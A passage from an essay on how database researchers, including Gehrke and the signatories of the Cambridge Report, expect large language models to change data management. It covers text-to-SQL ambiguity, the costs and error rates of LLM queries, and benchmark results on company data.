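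Forsgren made the detailed predictions in the episode. She imagined LLMs cleaning up old code, checking its security and managing servers. Further ahead, LLMs might run programs and reason about them while people only gave direction. She agreed that some of the next level would be language, but she also wanted diagrams. Writing code had been her best way to understand a large program, and people who wrote less code would need another way to picture how a program worked.

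Earlier in the conversation, Gehrke said that current AI "can be nearly intelligent or it is intelligent". He was explaining why he loved computers and did not choose between the two, so the remark is weak evidence of whether he thinks AI is intelligent.

The Kiciman episode has little about LLMs. Kiciman works on preventing AI systems from giving attackers new ways in, but he mentioned this only briefly, and Gehrke chose to ask about his career changes "rather than talking about the topics". They also discussed what makes a large system good. Gehrke said someone had once told him that engineers working close to the user have to do whatever makes the user happy, but that the foundations should be simple and elegant. Kiciman replied that simplicity lets one team change its layer without having to consult the team above it every ten minutes.

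Neither of them applied this to LLMs, but it exposes a weakness in the comparison with assembly. Compilers are good foundations in Kiciman's sense. The rules of the programming language determine what the compiled program must do, and compilers follow them so reliably that programmers almost never look at the compiled code. A request in English has no such rules. It leaves many details open, and the same model may fill them in differently from one time to the next.

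The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls programming by written request "Software 3.0". Slides from the software company JUXT list how one would verify Software 2.0 and Software 3.0, giving accuracy on a test set for 2.0 and three question marks for 3.0.

Gehrke's expectation about the two loops has held up well. In *What will new developers do when AI writes the code?*, an article on a Microsoft site, Russinovich and Hanselman (2026) describe AI "designing the architecture, writing the code, and fixing the problems", which is far more than suggesting the next few lines. They are senior engineers at a company that sells such tools, so they have a reason to describe the tools generously. Yet they also "implore" readers not to ship AI-written code "sight unseen". They are launching a programme with Carnegie Mellon University that pairs junior engineers with experienced ones, as hospitals do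 with new nurses. Programmers routinely ship assembly without looking at it, but as long as senior engineers at Microsoft think that somebody has to look at AI-written code, that code has not become the layer that Gehrke imagined.

People could stop reading the code if a computer could check it against an exact statement of what it must do, as proof checkers do in mathematics. But very few customers can describe the software they want that exactly.

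## What do Gehrke and his fellow database researchers expect large models to do to data management?

Database users have long written exact statements of what they want. A query in SQL, the standard database language, describes a result, such as all unpaid invoices over €1,000, and the database system chooses how to find it. The system may read the whole table or look the amounts up in an index, and if the query combines two tables, it may start with either. It estimates which plan will be fastest, but every correct plan gives the same answer. Two accountants who run the same query on the same data can therefore expect the same total, and a third can read the query to see how they got it.

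A database system also protects records while many people change them at once. When a bank moves money between accounts, the system records both halves of the transfer or neither. Companies rely on these guarantees for their payroll and accounts, which must be exactly right. LLMs offer no such guarantees. They choose words by probability, so the same question may get a different answer each time. *Making LLMs Work for Enterprise Data Tasks* (2024) names this lack of reproducibility, along with cost and delay, as an obstacle to using them on company data.

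### The Cambridge Report

Gehrke has given no known talk or interview on LLMs and databases. The only evidence of his view is the Cambridge Report, the joint text from the October 2023 meeting, published in April 2025. Database researchers have written such reports about every five years since the late 1980s, and Gehrke also signed the ones published in 2008 and 2016. *Where Does Academic Database Research Go From Here?* (2025), a paper for an open conference panel, describes the series as the work of a select group of senior academics who meet behind closed doors. The Cambridge Report contains what a group of established researchers could agree on, and any of them may hold stronger views in either direction.

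Ailamaki and colleagues were optimistic about LLMs as an interface to databases. They expected people to ask questions in ordinary language and to get help with designing tables, reading manuals and tuning settings. They also thought LLMs would extend databases beyond tables, and wrote that it was "no longer science fiction" to query thousands of documents or images for names, trends and figures. They said these technologies could revolutionize how data systems understand users, data and programs, but only "if fully realized".

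They were more doubtful about using LLMs inside the database. LLMs did well on public text-to-SQL tests but much worse on companies' private data unless the prompt included past queries or an expert's knowledge. Even the best models had trouble with the basic idea that a table is a set, so the order of its rows means nothing. Given what LLMs cost to run, the signatories thought they were unlikely to be a sensible way to plan queries. They also doubted that the parts of a database system would ever replace their fixed interfaces with natural language.

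They were unsure whether LLMs could solve data integration, the work of combining records from different sources. Column names alone rarely show whether two tables describe the same things, and billions of rows won't fit in a prompt.

Much of the research that Gehrke and his fellow researchers asked for concerns ways to check the model's work, including verification steps, human oversight, query debuggers, and explanations that help users decide whether to trust a query. They also wanted universities to teach less SQL syntax and more analytical thinking. They did not say when they expected any of these problems to be solved.

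### Turning a question into a query

A small example shows why checking is hard. It is an illustration and does not come from Gehrke or the Cambridge Report. A shop has a table called `reviews` with four rows:

| product | stars |
|---|---|
| Lamp | 5 |
| Lamp | 5 |
| Lamp | 5 |
| Chair | 1 |

The manager asks, "What is the average rating of our products?" A program sends the question to an LLM, together with the names of the table and its columns. The LLM writes a query, the database runs it, and the program shows the manager the result. The LLM might write this:

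```sql
SELECT AVG(stars) FROM reviews;
```

The answer is (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 4. But it might also write this:

```sql
SELECT AVG(product_average)
FROM (SELECT AVG(stars) AS product_average
      FROM reviews GROUP BY product) AS p;
```

This query finds the average for each product and then averages those, so the answer is (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. Both queries are valid SQL and reasonable readings of the question. The database would reject a misspelt column name, but if the manager meant the other average, it would return the wrong answer without an error.

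LLMs do make this mistake. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that averaged books' average ratings instead of the individual review ratings.

It helps if the LLM states its assumptions. In *How Large Language Models Will Disrupt Data Management*, Castro Fernandez, Elmore and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the layout of two tables and asked for each employee's manager. It wrote a plausible query and explained how it had assumed the tables were linked. But the query used an inner join, which silently drops any employee whose department is missing from the second table. Someone who knows SQL might notice this, but text-to-SQL is mainly for people who don't know it.

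Public test scores are a poor guide to how often this goes wrong. The best systems score 91.2% on Spider, the test the Cambridge Report mentions, but its questions may have been in the models' training data. Ma and colleagues also cite error rates of 52.8% and 62.8% in the reference material of two newer text-to-SQL tests, so a model that scores well on those may partly be repeating the testers' mistakes.

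### Asking a model about every row

Some questions have no good SQL query. For example, a company that wants to know how many customers threatened to cancel can't search for one word, because people phrase a threat in many ways. Some database systems can now call an LLM from inside a query. The system first applies the ordinary conditions, such as a date range, then puts the text of each remaining row into a prompt with the question. The LLM returns yes or no, and the database counts or sorts these answers like the values in any other column.

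As another illustration, suppose there are 100,000 messages and each takes 400 tokens including the instructions, for a total of 40 million tokens. At $2.50 per million, OpenAI's input price for GPT-4o in February 2025, one run costs $100, while an ordinary count costs almost nothing. If a date condition first cuts the messages to 5,000, the cost falls to $5. Database systems have always tried to run the filters that need the least computation first, and doing so matters far more here.

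The errors are a bigger problem than the cost. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 customers really threatened to cancel, and the LLM judges 95% of messages correctly, whether or not they contain a threat. It finds 1,900 of the real threats but also wrongly flags 4,900 of the other 98,000 messages. The query returns 6,800 customers, more than three times the true number, and only 28% of them made a threat.

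If staff check a random sample by hand, they can estimate the error rates and correct the total. Here they would subtract 5% of 100,000 from 6,800 and divide the remaining 1,800 by 0.9 to get 2,000, but they still would not know which customers to call.

Comparing two tables is much more expensive, because the simplest method asks the LLM about every possible pair. In *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering*, Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues (2025) calculated that matching 1,000 payments to 1,000 invoices this way would cost $1,462, and matching 10,000 to 10,000 would cost $146,165. One remedy is to show the model one payment and a batch of invoices at a time, which needs far fewer calls.

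### Databases that serve models

The Cambridge Report also suggests that database research could help LLM developers, who have to store enormous collections of text and images, filter out poor or biased data, and keep track of labels. Database researchers have decades of experience with exploring and summarising large data sets, and Ailamaki and colleagues thought they could adapt it to this work.

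A model in use also needs data that wasn't in its training set, such as a company's current contracts. Developers usually supply it through retrieval-augmented generation. A program cuts the documents into passages, and a neural network turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the program converts it to numbers in the same way, the database finds the closest passages, and the program adds them to the prompt. With billions of passages, comparing the question with every one takes too long, so the database uses an index that quickly finds most of the closest ones.

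Search gets harder when the user is allowed to see only some of the documents. If the database picks the ten closest passages and then removes the forbidden ones, nothing may be left. If it removes the forbidden ones first, an index built for the whole collection may work badly on the passages that remain. The signatories asked for better ways to combine the two steps. An assistant that searches a company's files, like Microsoft's Copilot, has to deal with this problem.

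Agents, which are LLMs that can use tools, look at the results and decide what to do next, put a different kind of load on a database. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) expect agents to become the main users of data systems. Two of the researchers, Aditya Parameswaran and Matei Zaharia, also signed the Cambridge Report. The team had GPT-4o-mini make 50 separate attempts at each question in a text-to-SQL test and compared the steps the database would carry out. Often fewer than 10–20% of the steps were distinct, so a database that recognised the repeats could avoid most of the work.

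In a second experiment, OpenAI's o3 made an average of 12.7 queries per task, and 10.4 when the researchers told it where to find the relevant information. They would like databases to provide such hints. For example, if an agent searches for "CA" and finds nothing, the database could return a note that the table uses full state names.

### Disruption, and results from real company data

In 2023, Castro Fernandez and colleagues had been bolder than the Cambridge group. They wrote that LLMs would solve text-to-SQL "for most queries" and make several old problems of data integration much easier, though they warned that LLMs could be "subtly wrong". They also thought people worried too much about cost, since a network that took six days to train in 2012 had a far more accurate successor by 2018 that trained in 18 minutes. One of them, Michael Franklin, also signed the Cambridge Report, which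 is much more cautious about integration. That he put his name to both is a good reason not to read the report as a full account of what Gehrke thinks.

The best test of the two positions used real customer data from the German software company SAP. Bodensohn and colleagues took 100 widely used tables, with a median of 473,038 rows, and asked LLMs to label what each column contained. They scored the results with F1, which is 1 when every label is correct and falls with wrong or missing labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models in this test, scored 0.93 on public sports tables and 0.38 on SAP's. When the researchers increased the number of possible labels from 200 to SAP's full 5,089, it scored 0.22. On columns that customers had added, it scored 0.15.

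They also asked whether a given payment paid a given invoice, using 2,000 pairs modelled on real company data, and made the task harder in stages:

| Stage (F1 score) | Llama 3.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| With typical errors | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Also with split or combined payments | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
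| Also with invoices spread over several tables | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The first row is close to the problem academics usually set, and the last is close to what an accounts department faces. On split and combined payments, the models made few false matches but missed many real ones, which staff would have to find.

A third test used SIGNAL, an SAP query language that resembles SQL. With examples and the full documentation in the prompt, the best model answered only 35% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o did worse with the documentation (20%) than with the examples alone (27%). It kept writing ordinary SQL, even when instructed not to.

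These results strongly support what the Cambridge group said about private data, and *Mind the Data Gap* (2024) reports a similar gap on another set of company data. But all the models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

Ma and colleagues tested newer models, though still not the latest. They interviewed six companies that were building data agents, then wrote 104 questions with the same difficulties. The data for each question is spread across at least two databases, customer or product numbers may not match, and some facts have to be extracted from text. GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. GPT-5.5 got 70% right at least once in five attempts, so on a good number of questions it was right on one run and wrong on another, which database users are not used to.

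The researchers had to damage clean public data to imitate messy company data, so 57% does not predict the result at any particular firm. Their scoring was also lenient in accepting replies that contained the right answer alongside wrong statements. The pattern of errors is more useful than the score. The agents usually found the right tables, then made mistakes in planning or carrying out the calculation. To extract facts from text, they nearly always wrote fixed search patterns, and one pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". An LLM call on each row would probably have avoided that mistake, at the price worked out above. *DAComp* (Lei and colleagues, 2026), which tested longer jobs, found success rates under 20% for data engineering.

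Companies are already using these systems without waiting for better scores. According to Ma and colleagues, Uber's query-writing system handles over 1.2 million queries a month, and thousands of OpenAI employees use an agent that searches 70,000 data sets. The Cambridge Report is out of date in treating agents mainly as an emerging research topic.

The signatories' doubt about using LLMs to process queries also looks weaker. In *Towards AI-Generated Database Management Systems*, Trummer (2026) describes GenDB, in which several LLM agents write code for complex queries and tailor it to one database and its hardware. He reports that the code often runs much faster than classical database systems. The signatories objected to the cost of running an LLM, but that cost matters less if a company can pay once for the code and use it many times.

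Database researchers still disagree about how much will change. In 2025 the SIGMOD conference held a panel on whether AI was a new beginning for databases or a "boulevard of broken dreams". Its organisers, one of them a signatory of the Cambridge Report, wrote that commercial databases had adopted AI only incrementally. A year later another signatory, Guoliang Li, proposed a panel on data agents for the VLDB conference. In *Data Agents*, Li and Luo (2026) called such agents "an existential challenge and a tremendous opportunity" for the field, because users might bypass the usual ways of accessing a database. Li and Luo planned to ask the audience whether natural language would replace SQL for half of all analytics tasks by 2030.
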